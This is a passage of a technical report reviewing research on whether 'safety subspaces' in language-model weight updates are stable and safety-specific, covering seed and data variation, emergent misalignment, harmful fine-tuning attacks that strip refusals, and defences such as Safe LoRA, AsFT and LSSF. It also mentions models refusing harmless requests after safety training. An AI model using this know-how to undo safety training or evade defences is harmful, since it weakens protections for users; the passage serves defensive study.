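| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

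The subspaces from two runs on the same kind of data overlap far more than random subspaces do, but are far from identical. When the second run uses a different kind of data, about two thirds to three quarters of this overlap remains on Qwen, but only a quarter to a third remains on SmolLM2. An overlap of 0.3 between two alignment runs on Qwen would therefore be weak evidence about alignment, because an alignment run and a Wikipedia run would already overlap by about 0.2. On the input side, Altaf found that the pairs rank in the same order, but runs on different data overlap even less.

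The longer of the two code runs in the fourth row used nearly all the files of the shorter one and took about 2.7 times as many steps. Despite the difference in length, their signed cosine on Qwen was 0.448, compared with 0.083 for two runs of equal length on mostly different files. A large part of the update seems to be a response to the particular files, although the long and short runs may also have had the same seed. Shared examples can't explain all the agreement, since the two Wikipedia runs on Qwen had only 1 percent of their examples in common and still reached a cosine of 0.080.

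For preference training, the signed cosine distinguishes a second real run from the half-swapped control, but subspace overlap doesn't. The second real run has a cosine of 0.084 with the first real run and 0.001 with the control, although it shares 16 percent of its training pairs with each. The amount of shared data can't explain that difference, so the labels probably do. But there was only one control run, and the two real runs learned to different degrees, choosing the better answer in 65 and 74 percent of new pairs.

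### How close each run is to the common subspace

If the noise in the two runs is independent and equally strong, the square root of the overlap between their subspaces estimates each run's overlap with the common subspace. For the instruction runs, this estimate is about 0.57 on Qwen and 0.71 on SmolLM2, so one run's top-16 subspace would contain the equivalent of about nine of the sixteen common dimensions on Qwen and eleven on SmolLM2 (this report's calculation).

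These are upper estimates, because the rule gives too high a value when some directions are more accurate than others. In the extreme case, the overlaps with the common subspace would be only 0.32 and 0.51.

Applying the same rule to runs on different data raises an overlap of 0.20 to 0.45, although the signed cosines between those runs are close to zero. The "common subspace" in this calculation is therefore the set of output directions that the runs commonly use, which can differ from the column space of the common update $S$. The noise model behind the rule also predicted much higher overlaps than Altaf measured, which is another reason to treat 0.57 and 0.71 as rough values.

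### Changing only the seed

Reruns on identical data can agree much more closely. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, the two LoRA runs trained on the same mathematics solutions had top output directions with a cosine of 0.99. The median angle between their top-8 subspaces was 26 degrees, compared with 76 degrees for unrelated runs. This is a weaker test of stability than Altaf's because the data stayed the same. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of the data alone.

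The input directions of these runs barely agreed, with a cosine of 0.07. A short calculation shows why LoRA has this effect. LoRA's update is $BA$, where $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at random. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss for the full matrix. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

$$B = -\eta\, G A^\top, \qquad BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

If one term $\sigma g h^\top$ dominates $G$, the update is $-\eta\sigma\, g\,(A^\top A h)^\top$. Its output direction is $g$ for any $A$, but its input direction is $A^\top A h$, which mixes $h$ with random directions. For an $A$ with 32 rows and 2,560 columns, the input directions from two seeds would have a cosine of about 0.012 (this report's calculation). The measured value is higher, perhaps because $A$ also changes during training.

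*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) tested the effect of the starting values by swapping them, so that $A$ starts at zero and $B$ at random. The pattern of similarities between the learned matrices largely reversed too. This affects how to interpret the early seed comparison in the original LoRA paper, because that comparison looked at the input side, where the random start has the most influence.

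Different weights can still produce nearly the same model. Across the 15 LoRA seeds in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, agreement between the changes in a single module's output on real inputs was only 0.15, but it was 0.74 to 0.82 by the final layer. In the mathematics study, interpolating between two seeds' updates did not raise the loss.

### Changing the objective

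The same mathematics study compared six training objectives on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It kept the seed, the random matrix $A$ and the pool of solutions fixed, and measured the angles between top-10 output subspaces in 144 attention matrices. The angles below are medians over the matrices, relative to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Objective | What it changes | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Cosine of top output directions |
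|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampled tuning (RFT) | Uses only correct solutions | 6.7° | 36° | 0.97–0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights solutions by their reward | 8.2° | 40° | 0.97–0.98 |
| Offline GRPO | Compares each solution's reward with its group's | 18.5° | 76° | 0.78–0.80 |
| DFT | Weights each token's loss by its probability | 26.7° | 85° | 0.64–0.67 |
| DPO | Compares correct and incorrect solutions | 54.6° | 90° | 0.11 |

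Dropping the incorrect solutions barely moves the strongest directions, but the largest of the ten angles is still 36 degrees. A subspace can therefore look very stable at $k=1$ and much less stable at $k=10$. On the output side, RFT and RIFT move the top direction about as little as a new seed does, while the other objectives move it much more.

The order reverses on the input side, where the top directions of SFT, RFT, RIFT and offline GRPO have cosines of 0.99 to 1.00 with each other, but two seeds of the same objective reach only 0.07. Most of this apparent agreement between objectives probably comes from starting with the same $A$.

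The DPO result is harder to interpret because the run differed in more than its objective. It used about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 solutions, had a learning rate ten times smaller, and produced an update with a norm 13 times smaller. The study found that a tenfold change in learning rate alone reduces the cosine between two whole SFT updates to about 0.55, so we can't attribute the entire 54.6 degrees to the objective. The two subspaces are still somewhat related, since random subspaces of this size would have a smallest angle of roughly 80 to 85 degrees (this report's estimate).

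Online GRPO, where the model trains on its own new solutions, was almost perpendicular to SFT, with a signed cosine of 0.025. This suggests that some of the agreement between the other methods comes from training on the same fixed solutions. None of these runs involved safety training, and all of them started from an instruction-tuned model, but it would still be risky to assume that a subspace from supervised safety training also contains the effect of DPO or reinforcement learning.

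### Changing the safety dataset

Li and colleagues applied the same method to ten safety datasets, locating one safety region per dataset in each model. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of components that appear in all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one. They also repeated the comparison after removing components that the same method selected for harmless requests.

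| Method | What the region consists of | Does it train a model? | IoU | IoU without the harmless-request region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | No | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | No | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | No | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights of a LoRA update | Yes | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

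The fourth method in the study, SafeLayer, looks for a range of consecutive layers. It doesn't train a model either, and Li and colleagues could not find a unique range with it. So only NLSR's results include variation from training. NLSR trains a LoRA safety update on each dataset, extrapolates it to get a more strongly aligned model, reduces its rank and keeps the 20 percent of weights with the largest values. Its IoU was 0.01 on Mistral-7B, but 0.39 and 0.45 on the other two models.

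IoU can only stay the same or fall as we add datasets, because each new region can remove components from the intersection and add others to the union. Suppose a share $c$ of every region is a fixed core and the rest is different each time. For two and for ten regions,

$$\text{IoU}_2 = \frac{c}{2-c}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{10} = \frac{c}{10-9c}.$$

An IoU of 0.28 over ten datasets would then mean that the core makes up about 80 percent of each region and that any two regions have an IoU of 0.66, while an IoU of 0.72 would mean a core of 96 percent (this report's calculations). These figures are only illustrative, because real regions contain components that appear in some datasets and not others. But they show that an IoU of 0.28 over ten datasets is weaker evidence of instability than an overlap of 0.28 between two runs would be.

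Larger regions also overlap more. SNIP's IoU on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.29 to 0.42 when the region grew from 1 to 9 percent of the weights, so comparisons between methods depend partly on each method's threshold.

The source of the data mattered more than the particular sample. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection of harmful questions, and the tenth was the original dataset for each method. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the harmless-request components removed, adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU by 23.7 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for adding another sample from the collection. A researcher who used only the nine datasets from the collection might conclude that the region had converged.

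Li and colleagues also tried datasets that each covered a single category of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, regions agreed more when the categories were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

### Which weights move in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which weights changed in different training runs. The paper counts DPO as reinforcement learning and treats a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Two DPO runs with different seeds each changed 36.7 percent of the weights. About 60.5 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7 percent expected by chance.

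When the training data changed instead, the second run moved only 14.6 percent of the weights, and 67.1 percent of those had also moved in the first. When the seed, data and algorithm all changed, 59.1 percent of the weights that moved in one run also moved in the other, compared with 23.0 percent expected by chance. In the reverse direction, the overlap was 33.2 percent, compared with 12.9 percent by chance.

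The chance values are probably too low. These models store weights in bf16, so the same update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one. Since the runs with different seeds start from the same model, they would tend to change the same small weights even if their updates were unrelated. A better baseline would use random weights of matching size (this report's suggestion).

Even a large overlap in the weights that two runs change wouldn't show that their top singular directions agree, because the runs can change those weights by unrelated amounts or in opposite directions. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had over 99 percent of the maximum rank, so the changed weights do not confine the update to a small subspace.

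### Agreement in activations and in behaviour

Studies of emergent misalignment have reported much higher agreement, but mostly between activations. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Researchers can find a direction associated with this behaviour by averaging the difference in activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, in which such directions from different datasets had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. The paper notes that every model was a low-rank fine-tune of the same released checkpoint. It also reports that removing a misalignment subspace from the activations abolished the misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradient didn't.

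The agreement also depends on the format of the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice on Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the medical advice as code reduced the cosine with the original medical direction to 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse. A direction can therefore look universal if the datasets all have a similar format.

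The location of a change may be more stable than its direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ranked the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, by their contribution to the misaligned behaviour. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models, far more overlap than expected by chance among hundreds of heads.

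New seeds can also change how safe a model is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions with five seeds each, then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes over one dataset, the share of requests that the Llama model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Some of this spread comes from randomness in generating the answers, which also varied between runs. A test that removes a subspace from only one model per condition could therefore find a difference of several percentage points even if removing it had no effect.

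### How many runs to average

Averaging $R$ independent runs leaves $S$ unchanged and divides the standard deviation of independent noise by $\sqrt R$. In noise units, the strength $t$ of each common direction grows by a factor of $\sqrt R$, so in a square matrix the squared cosine with the true direction becomes

$$\cos^2\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{R\,t^2}$$

once $R\,t^2$ exceeds 1. A direction with $t = 0.8$ is invisible in one run, but after four runs it has an effective strength of 1.6 and a squared cosine of about 0.61.

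The signed cosine $c$ between two runs predicts how much of the average's energy is common, even if the noise is concentrated in a few directions:

$$\text{common share} = \frac{R\,c}{1 + (R-1)\,c}.$$

Psychologists use the same expression, the Spearman-Brown formula, to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. The last two columns below were calculated for this report by applying the formula to Altaf's cosines, treating averages over matrices as if they described one matrix.

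| Runs averaged | Squared cosine, $t = 0.8$ | Squared cosine, $t = 1.5$ | Common share, SFT on Qwen | Common share, DPO on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 19% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 32% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 48% | 27% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 65% | 42% |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 79% | 60% |

For DPO, about 11 runs would have to be averaged before the component they share made up half the energy of the average. For LoRA's top input direction, which has a cosine of 0.07 between seeds, it would take about 13. It may therefore be more practical to use only the output side of LoRA updates, or to fine-tune all the weights.

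Averaging works less well when the runs vary along strong directions. If each run varies along a different direction, averaging four runs reduces each variation to a quarter of its strength. But if they all vary along the same direction, as in recipe B, the variation shrinks more slowly. In that recipe, every run puts 1 on the second axis and either $+3$ or $-3$ on the first. After averaging four runs, the first axis still has a strength of at least 1.5 in five cases out of eight, and in those cases the SVD ranks the wrong direction first.

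### A procedure for repeated runs

Testing directions on runs that played no part in finding them helps to catch such errors. For one weight matrix, this report suggests the following steps:

1. Decide what the subspace should survive: a new seed, a new sample, another data source or another objective. If the sample should vary, make sure that the runs don't share examples.
2. Train at least four runs from the same base model, keeping the weights in 32-bit precision. For LoRA, draw a new $A$ each time.
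3. Compute the signed cosines and principal angles for every pair, on both sides and for several values of $k$. Compare them with runs on unrelated data as well as with random subspaces.
4. Average the differences from half of the runs and compute the singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ of the result.
5. In each remaining run, compute $u_i^\top D_r v_i$, where $D_r$ is that run's checkpoint difference. Keep a direction if these strengths are consistently positive and large compared with their spread.
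6. Exchange the two halves and repeat. Then average all the runs for the final estimate, and place $k$ where the held-out strengths drop clearly.

With independent noise, the fifth step is very sensitive. In an 896 by 896 matrix, a direction with $t = 1.5$ found in the average of two runs would have a held-out strength about 35 times the standard deviation of the noise (this report's calculation). Real noise is less even, so the spread between runs is a safer guide than this theoretical value. With only two held-out runs, a strong direction with a random sign would come out positive in both one time in four. Five runs would reduce this to one in 32.

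Four runs give six pairs, but each run appears in three of them, so the six overlaps are not independent measurements. Extra runs take little compute at this scale. Altaf trained each instruction model in about three hours on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

Individual directions may fail the test even when a larger group of them passes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into simpler features. Across 96 autoencoders trained on the same GPT-2 activations, some features almost never reappeared, but together they spanned a similar subspace each time. The effective dimension of that subspace was about 60 percent of the available dimensions, so some of the agreement would occur by chance. Pooling features from several seeds and keeping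 those that reappeared most often made the autoencoders more stable without making them less accurate. The equivalent for weight updates is to keep or drop nearly tied directions as a group.

### Working with a single released pair

Someone with only one released pair can't estimate $N$ from it, but can often train new runs from the same base model, without reproducing the developer's whole recipe. They can then compute the strength of each candidate direction from the released difference, $u_i^\top D_{\text{new}} v_i$, in several small safety fine-tunes and in matched runs on ordinary text. A strength that is consistently positive after safety training and near zero after ordinary training is evidence that the direction recurs. A strength near zero in both is harder to interpret, because the new recipe may be too different or too weak.

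Comparing other releases from the same base model can also help. If the top output directions of an instruction-tuned model also appear in the coding version, they probably result from training in general. This comparison takes little compute, but the amounts of training can differ so much that a lack of overlap would not prove that a direction is specific to alignment.

If neither option is available, the subspace can still describe the released model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to protect that model, since its behaviour depends on $D$ rather than on $S$ alone. Experiments on the model would then be needed to test whether the directions matter for its refusals. Supporting a claim about what safety training does in general would require more than one training run.

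Resampling the layers of a single model can't replace these runs. Altaf drew layers at random repeatedly to get a 95 percent interval of 0.30 to 0.33 for the overlap between the two instruction runs on Qwen. This interval describes how much the overlap varies between layers of these two models. Altaf warns that the intervals don't cover variation between runs. All the layers of a model learn from the same examples in the same order, so a third run could shift the overlap in all of them together. Resampling the rows or columns of $D$ has the same weakness. It leaves $N$ fixed, so it shows how stable $D$ is but doesn't reveal $S$.

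Intermediate checkpoints from one run are even more misleading, because a later checkpoint contains all the noise of an earlier one. Suppose $S = 0$ and training consists only of independent random steps of equal size. The difference halfway through training would still have a signed cosine of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with the final difference. If the learning rate follows a cosine decay, as in Altaf's runs, most of the movement happens early and the value rises to about 0.96 (this report's calculation, with step size proportional to the learning rate).

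Subtracting the halfway checkpoint from the final one removes this shared part, so comparing the first half of training with the second is a better check. It still isn't equivalent to a new run, because the second half starts from weights that the first half produced, often reuses the same examples, and may teach the model different things. Agreement between the halves would show only that the model kept moving in similar directions within one run.

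## Testing whether the subspace is specific to safety

A direction that reappears in every safety fine-tune may also appear in fine-tunes unrelated to safety. Testing whether it is specific to safety requires changing or removing it and comparing the effect on refusals with the effect on other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues did this with the aligned versions of five models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They also made safety-tuned versions by fine-tuning base models only on answers labelled as safe.

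### Keeping only the part inside the subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of these models again, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 unsafe answers to harmful questions. They projected each new update onto the top-$k$ output directions of the checkpoint difference $D$ and added only this projection back to the model. They tested the mathematics-trained models on school mathematics. For the models trained on unsafe answers, GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of responses to 500 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

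They used two random controls. "Shuffled" takes $k$ singular vectors of $D$ at random instead of the $k$ strongest, which tests whether their order matters. "Random" takes the top $k$ singular vectors of a random matrix, which tests whether $D$ matters at all. All projections in the table keep half of the available directions.

| Starting model | Maths, before → full update | Top | Shuffled | Random | Harm, before → full update | Top | Shuffled | Random |
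|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, aligned | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, aligned | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, aligned | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 |
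| Llama-3.2-1B, safety-tuned | 3.2% → 7.5% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.41 → 3.79 | 3.63 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, safety-tuned | 2.4% → 15.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 3.54 → 3.84 | 3.70 | 3.66 | 3.68 |

The top directions beat both controls in every row, for useful and harmful training alike. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect the model's behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

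However, as a share of the full update's effect, the top directions beat a random subspace by 13 to 33 percentage points for harmfulness but by only 9 to 14 for mathematics in the five aligned models (this report's calculation). The mathematics figures are rough because the published accuracies have only two digits, and each result seems to come from one training run. If the difference is real, it weakens the case for defences that confine later updates to the top directions of $D$, because harmful training works particularly well there.

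The safety-tuned rows are weaker evidence because safety tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's alignment lowered it to 1.74. A subspace estimated from such mild training may have little to do with safety.

### Why the retained energy grows in a straight line

Retained energy grows linearly with $k$ for the two controls because $k$ random output directions of an $m \times m$ matrix contain, on average, $k/m$ of any update's energy.

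For the top $k$ directions, the retained share is $e_1 + \dots + e_k$, where $e_i$ is the share of the later update's energy along the output direction $u_i$. Plotted against $k$, this is a straight line only if the shares are about equal, meaning that a direction's strength in $D$ barely predicts how much energy a later update has there. A straight line is therefore informative, but a small concentration in the top directions can be easy to miss on the plot. As an example constructed for this report, suppose the 16 strongest directions of a later update hold 20 percent of its energy and overlap by 0.2 with the top 16 directions of $D$. In an 896 by 896 matrix, the top 16 directions of $D$ would then contain about 5 percent of the update's energy. This is about three times the 1.8 percent expected by chance, but it raises the curve by less than four percentage points.

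Rounding may also have flattened the curve. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the models in bf16 and trained them with a learning rate of 0.00001. If the optimizer changed the bf16 weights directly, a typical weight of 0.02 could not change, because each step would be only about a sixth as large as needed to reach the next value. Only weights below about 0.004 would change (this report's calculation), and their scattered positions would spread the energy over many directions.

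Ponkshe and colleagues think the top directions have a stronger effect at equal energy because the model is more sensitive to changes there. The top directions may instead contain more of what the later training reliably taught, while the rest of the update is mostly run-specific variation. One could test the sensitivity explanation by adding equally strong random noise inside and outside the subspace. If it is correct, noise inside should do more damage.

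### Removing the subspace from a contaminated update

A more realistic attack hides harmful examples in useful data. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics problems and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the top-$k$ subspace. If that subspace were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen faster than mathematics accuracy, but the two fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

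The removal results appear only as plots. The numbers reported for contaminated training appear to come from keeping the subspace instead of removing it, because the scores rise with $k$ and the captions describe keeping it. For Qwen2.5-3B, keeping the top half of the directions gave 65 percent accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.69, compared with 64 percent and 1.57 for a random subspace. The full update gave 73 percent and 1.99.

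Further checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B make it unlikely that the projections broke the models. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at 61 to 62 percent for the 1.5B model and 64 to 65 percent for the 3B model, and the models refused only 3 to 6 percent of harmless requests. Projecting ten layers of the 1.5B model one at a time didn't separate safety from mathematics either.

These experiments are strong evidence against filtering later updates with $D$, but they don't show which directions the model's refusals depend on. Harmful training doesn't have to undo the alignment update along the same directions. Suppose alignment adds an output $u_1$ that makes the model refuse. Harmful training could leave $u_1$ alone and add a different output, $u_2$, that stops $u_1$ from affecting later layers. Removing everything along $u_1$ from the harmful update would then change nothing, even though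 the refusals depend on $u_1$. A more direct test is to remove directions from $D$ itself, as Perin and colleagues did. They found that three to six directions per matrix were enough to restore refusals, but this doesn't show that those directions are specific to refusals.

### Comparing updates and activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace outside the top directions of $D$ by comparing the updates from alignment, harmful training and mathematics training with each other. They expected the alignment and harmful updates to overlap most, since both affect safety. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces, but the most similar pair was usually the harmful and mathematics updates, and it was never the alignment and harmful updates in any layer of any of the five models.

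The comparison isn't entirely fair. The harmful and mathematics runs started from the same aligned model and used the same optimizer settings, while the developer's alignment run started from the base model and involved very different training. Some of the extra overlap could therefore come from the shared starting point.

This can't explain why mathematics training overlapped more with the safety update than harmful training did in the safety-tuned models. Both later runs started from the same safety-tuned weights. But the mathematics run had five times as many examples, so the amount of training could still matter. Only the signed cosine could show whether harmful training reverses the safety update.

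To check whether the results depend on the training method, Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned Llama-3.2-1B using only DPO, with 10,000 examples and 5,000 steps. They report the same patterns when they keep the subspace, remove it and compare the updates. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning isn't the cause of these patterns, although the check covers only one small model.

The last experiment compared the activations for mathematics problems with those for two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each. The activations overlapped more than expected by chance in every comparison, and the two harmful sets were sometimes less similar to each other than to mathematics. Harmless prompts that resemble ones a model might refuse gave the same result.

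High overlap doesn't rule out a small safety-specific part. If two kinds of prompts each use 20 directions and share 19 of them, their overlap is at least 0.95, but the remaining direction could determine whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept earlier findings that a single activation direction can switch refusals on and off in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace contains only safety.

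### Adding safety without losing ability

Zhou and colleagues make that stronger claim for LSSF, and their results are impressive. They first fine-tune an aligned model on 500 harmful examples and subtract the result from the original to get a safety vector. They then project this vector onto the subspace of layer outputs that the aligned model produces when refusing harmful requests. Adding the projected vector to other fine-tuned models should restore their refusals.

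In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received extra safety training on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 87 to 98 percent, but scores fell from 81.7 to 35.0 percent on following precise instructions and from 68.3 to 20.0 percent on difficult reasoning. Adding only the projected part of this update to the original model also raised refusals to 98 percent, apparently without harming the other two abilities, which scored 81.9 and 68.5 percent.

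It also worked on models that had lost their refusals while learning other tasks:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning | Task score: no repair | Whole safety vector | LSSF | Refusals: no repair | Whole safety vector | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classification | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Question classification | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical answers | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 11% | 91% | 99% |

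These results seem to conflict with the idea that no projection can separate safety from ability. However, Zhou and colleagues don't compare their subspace with a random one, or with shrinking the whole vector to the same size. A smaller safety vector might also restore refusals with little loss of ability. The size of the added part affected refusals in their tests. When they used a smaller subspace, refusals were incomplete, but giving its strongest directions more weight brought refusals close to the original model's.

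Zhou and colleagues also say that the subspace stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning, but they infer this from the successful repairs and don't compare the subspace before and after. A repair could succeed even if the subspace had moved, as long as the added outputs still triggered refusals.

### What near-orthogonality means

Two other lines of evidence for a separate safety subspace rely on angles close to 90 degrees. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the whole difference between the base and aligned models as one direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The updates had an average cosine of 0.0006 with this direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular to alignment.

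The random baseline looks far too high. Two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.0002, and two unrelated sets of seven billion weights about 0.00001 (this report's calculation). The harmful updates are not unusually close to perpendicular compared with these values. Yang and colleagues also don't compare the harmful updates with updates from harmless data. In Altaf's experiments, instruction and Wikipedia updates had a signed cosine of 0.004 to 0.006, so nearly perpendicular updates are normal even when neither dataset is harmful.

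Yang and colleagues' measurements of the model's behaviour are more informative. They moved the weights along each direction and recorded how far the weights could move before the model became unsafe.

| Model | Tolerance along alignment | Tolerance along harmful update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

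Part of this contrast is inevitable, because harmful training selects a direction that breaks refusals. The comparison with random directions is more relevant, and earlier work cited in the paper found that models also tolerate random changes of some size. The model can't tolerate large steps both ways along the alignment direction, because moving back by the full difference gives the base model. The published definition uses the largest tolerated step, so it may describe tolerance only on the safer side.

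The AsFT method itself fine-tunes a model with a penalty on the part of the update outside the alignment subspace. Averaged over four tasks, it reduced the share of harmful answers on Llama-2-7B from 35.5 to 6.9 percent and slightly improved task performance. For an update $X$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\lVert (I - C)X\rVert_F^2, \qquad C = \frac{DD^\top}{\lVert D\rVert_F}.$$

$C$ is the matrix Safe LoRA uses in place of an exact projector. With the sizes assumed earlier for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $C$ multiplies the strongest direction by 0.2 and the average direction by 0.001. So $I - C$ multiplies every direction by a factor between 0.8 and 1, and the penalty is almost the same as $\lambda\lVert X\rVert_F^2$, which discourages any large change (this report's calculation).

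This would also explain an experiment that seems to show direction matters. When Yang and colleagues instead penalised the part of the update along the alignment direction, harmfulness stayed high however large they made $\lambda$. But if that penalty uses $\lVert CX\rVert_F^2$, it is close to zero for most updates and would hardly constrain training. A comparison with a plain penalty on $\lVert X\rVert_F^2$ would show how much of AsFT's benefit comes from the alignment direction.

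*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* compares safety updates with the pretrained weights instead. It takes the top eight input directions of each and reports the largest cosine between a direction from the update and one from the pretrained weights. In the most similar matrices, this cosine typically stayed below 0.1 for LoRA safety training, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The paper argues that perpendicular input directions let LoRA add refusals without disturbing existing abilities.

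A value below 0.1 is close to chance. Among 224 matrices with 4,096 inputs, the largest cosine between random directions would be about 0.06 (this report's estimate). LoRA should give low values regardless of the training data, because its random matrix $A$ randomizes the input side of the update. In full fine-tuning, the input directions come from the layer's inputs, which often share a strong average component that the pretrained weights also respond to.

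The paper's best evidence for something specific to safety is a comparison with two other LoRA updates, trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples. The safety update was less similar to the pretrained weights than either of them and did less damage to general abilities. Since all three used LoRA, the random initialization of $A$ alone can't explain the difference, but the difference may still depend on how far training moved $A$ from that initialization.

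The effects on behaviour are clearer than the angles. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA safety training reduced successful jailbreaks from 18.3 to 0.45 percent, while the score on a general knowledge test fell only from 54.5 to 53.5 percent. Full fine-tuning on the same safety data reduced jailbreaks to 0.05 percent, but the knowledge score fell to 9.3 percent. Guessing would score higher than that on a four-option test, so the model was probably refusing to answer rather than lacking the knowledge. The paper reports that such models often refused harmless requests.

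LoRA also changed the model's internal activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though its weight changes were larger in most layers. This is good evidence that a safety update can act selectively, but an update can do so without occupying a subspace that no other training uses.

### Which disagreements are real

The four studies use similar words for different measurements.

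| Study | Source of the subspace | Size | Fine-tuning | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Weight difference | 1–99% of directions | Full | Other updates and random subspaces |
| Zhou and colleagues | Activations during refusals | Chosen by entropy | LoRA and full | Whole safety vector and other repair methods |
| Yang and colleagues | Weight difference | One direction, but a full matrix in the method | Mostly LoRA | Harmful updates and random directions |
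| *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* | Safety update | Eight directions | LoRA and full | Pretrained weights |

Two updates can be almost perpendicular and still have overlapping subspaces, as with Altaf's instruction and Wikipedia updates. A LoRA update can also be perpendicular to the pretrained weights on the input side while sharing output directions with other updates.

Studies disagree about whether keeping updates inside the alignment subspace protects a model. Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and AsFT are all based on the idea that it does. Ponkshe and colleagues found that, at equal energy, updates inside the subspace were more harmful than updates in a random one. The most likely explanation is that these defences work largely by making the update smaller. I trust the equal-energy comparison more because it removes the effect of size, but nobody can be sure without comparing the defences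 with uniform shrinkage of the update.

The disagreement over whether safety can be separated from ability is less direct, because Zhou and colleagues add refusals to a model, while Ponkshe and colleagues try to filter harmful learning out of an update. Adding a well-chosen safety component could work even if harmful learning can use almost any direction.

### Separating geometry from function

Altaf's test with random updates shows why these questions can't be answered from an update's singular values alone. The real post-training update improved Qwen3-0.6B, while one with the same singular values but random directions severely damaged its performance. Adding Gaussian noise of the same size to the instruction-tuned model did almost as much damage, cutting its accuracy on school mathematics from 64.5 to 11.9 percent.

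The choice of test also matters, because perplexity alone would make the update that produced a working assistant look more harmful than a random one. Altaf also measured the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. It rose from 18.1 to 33.1 after either kind of random update, and to 50.1 after the real one.

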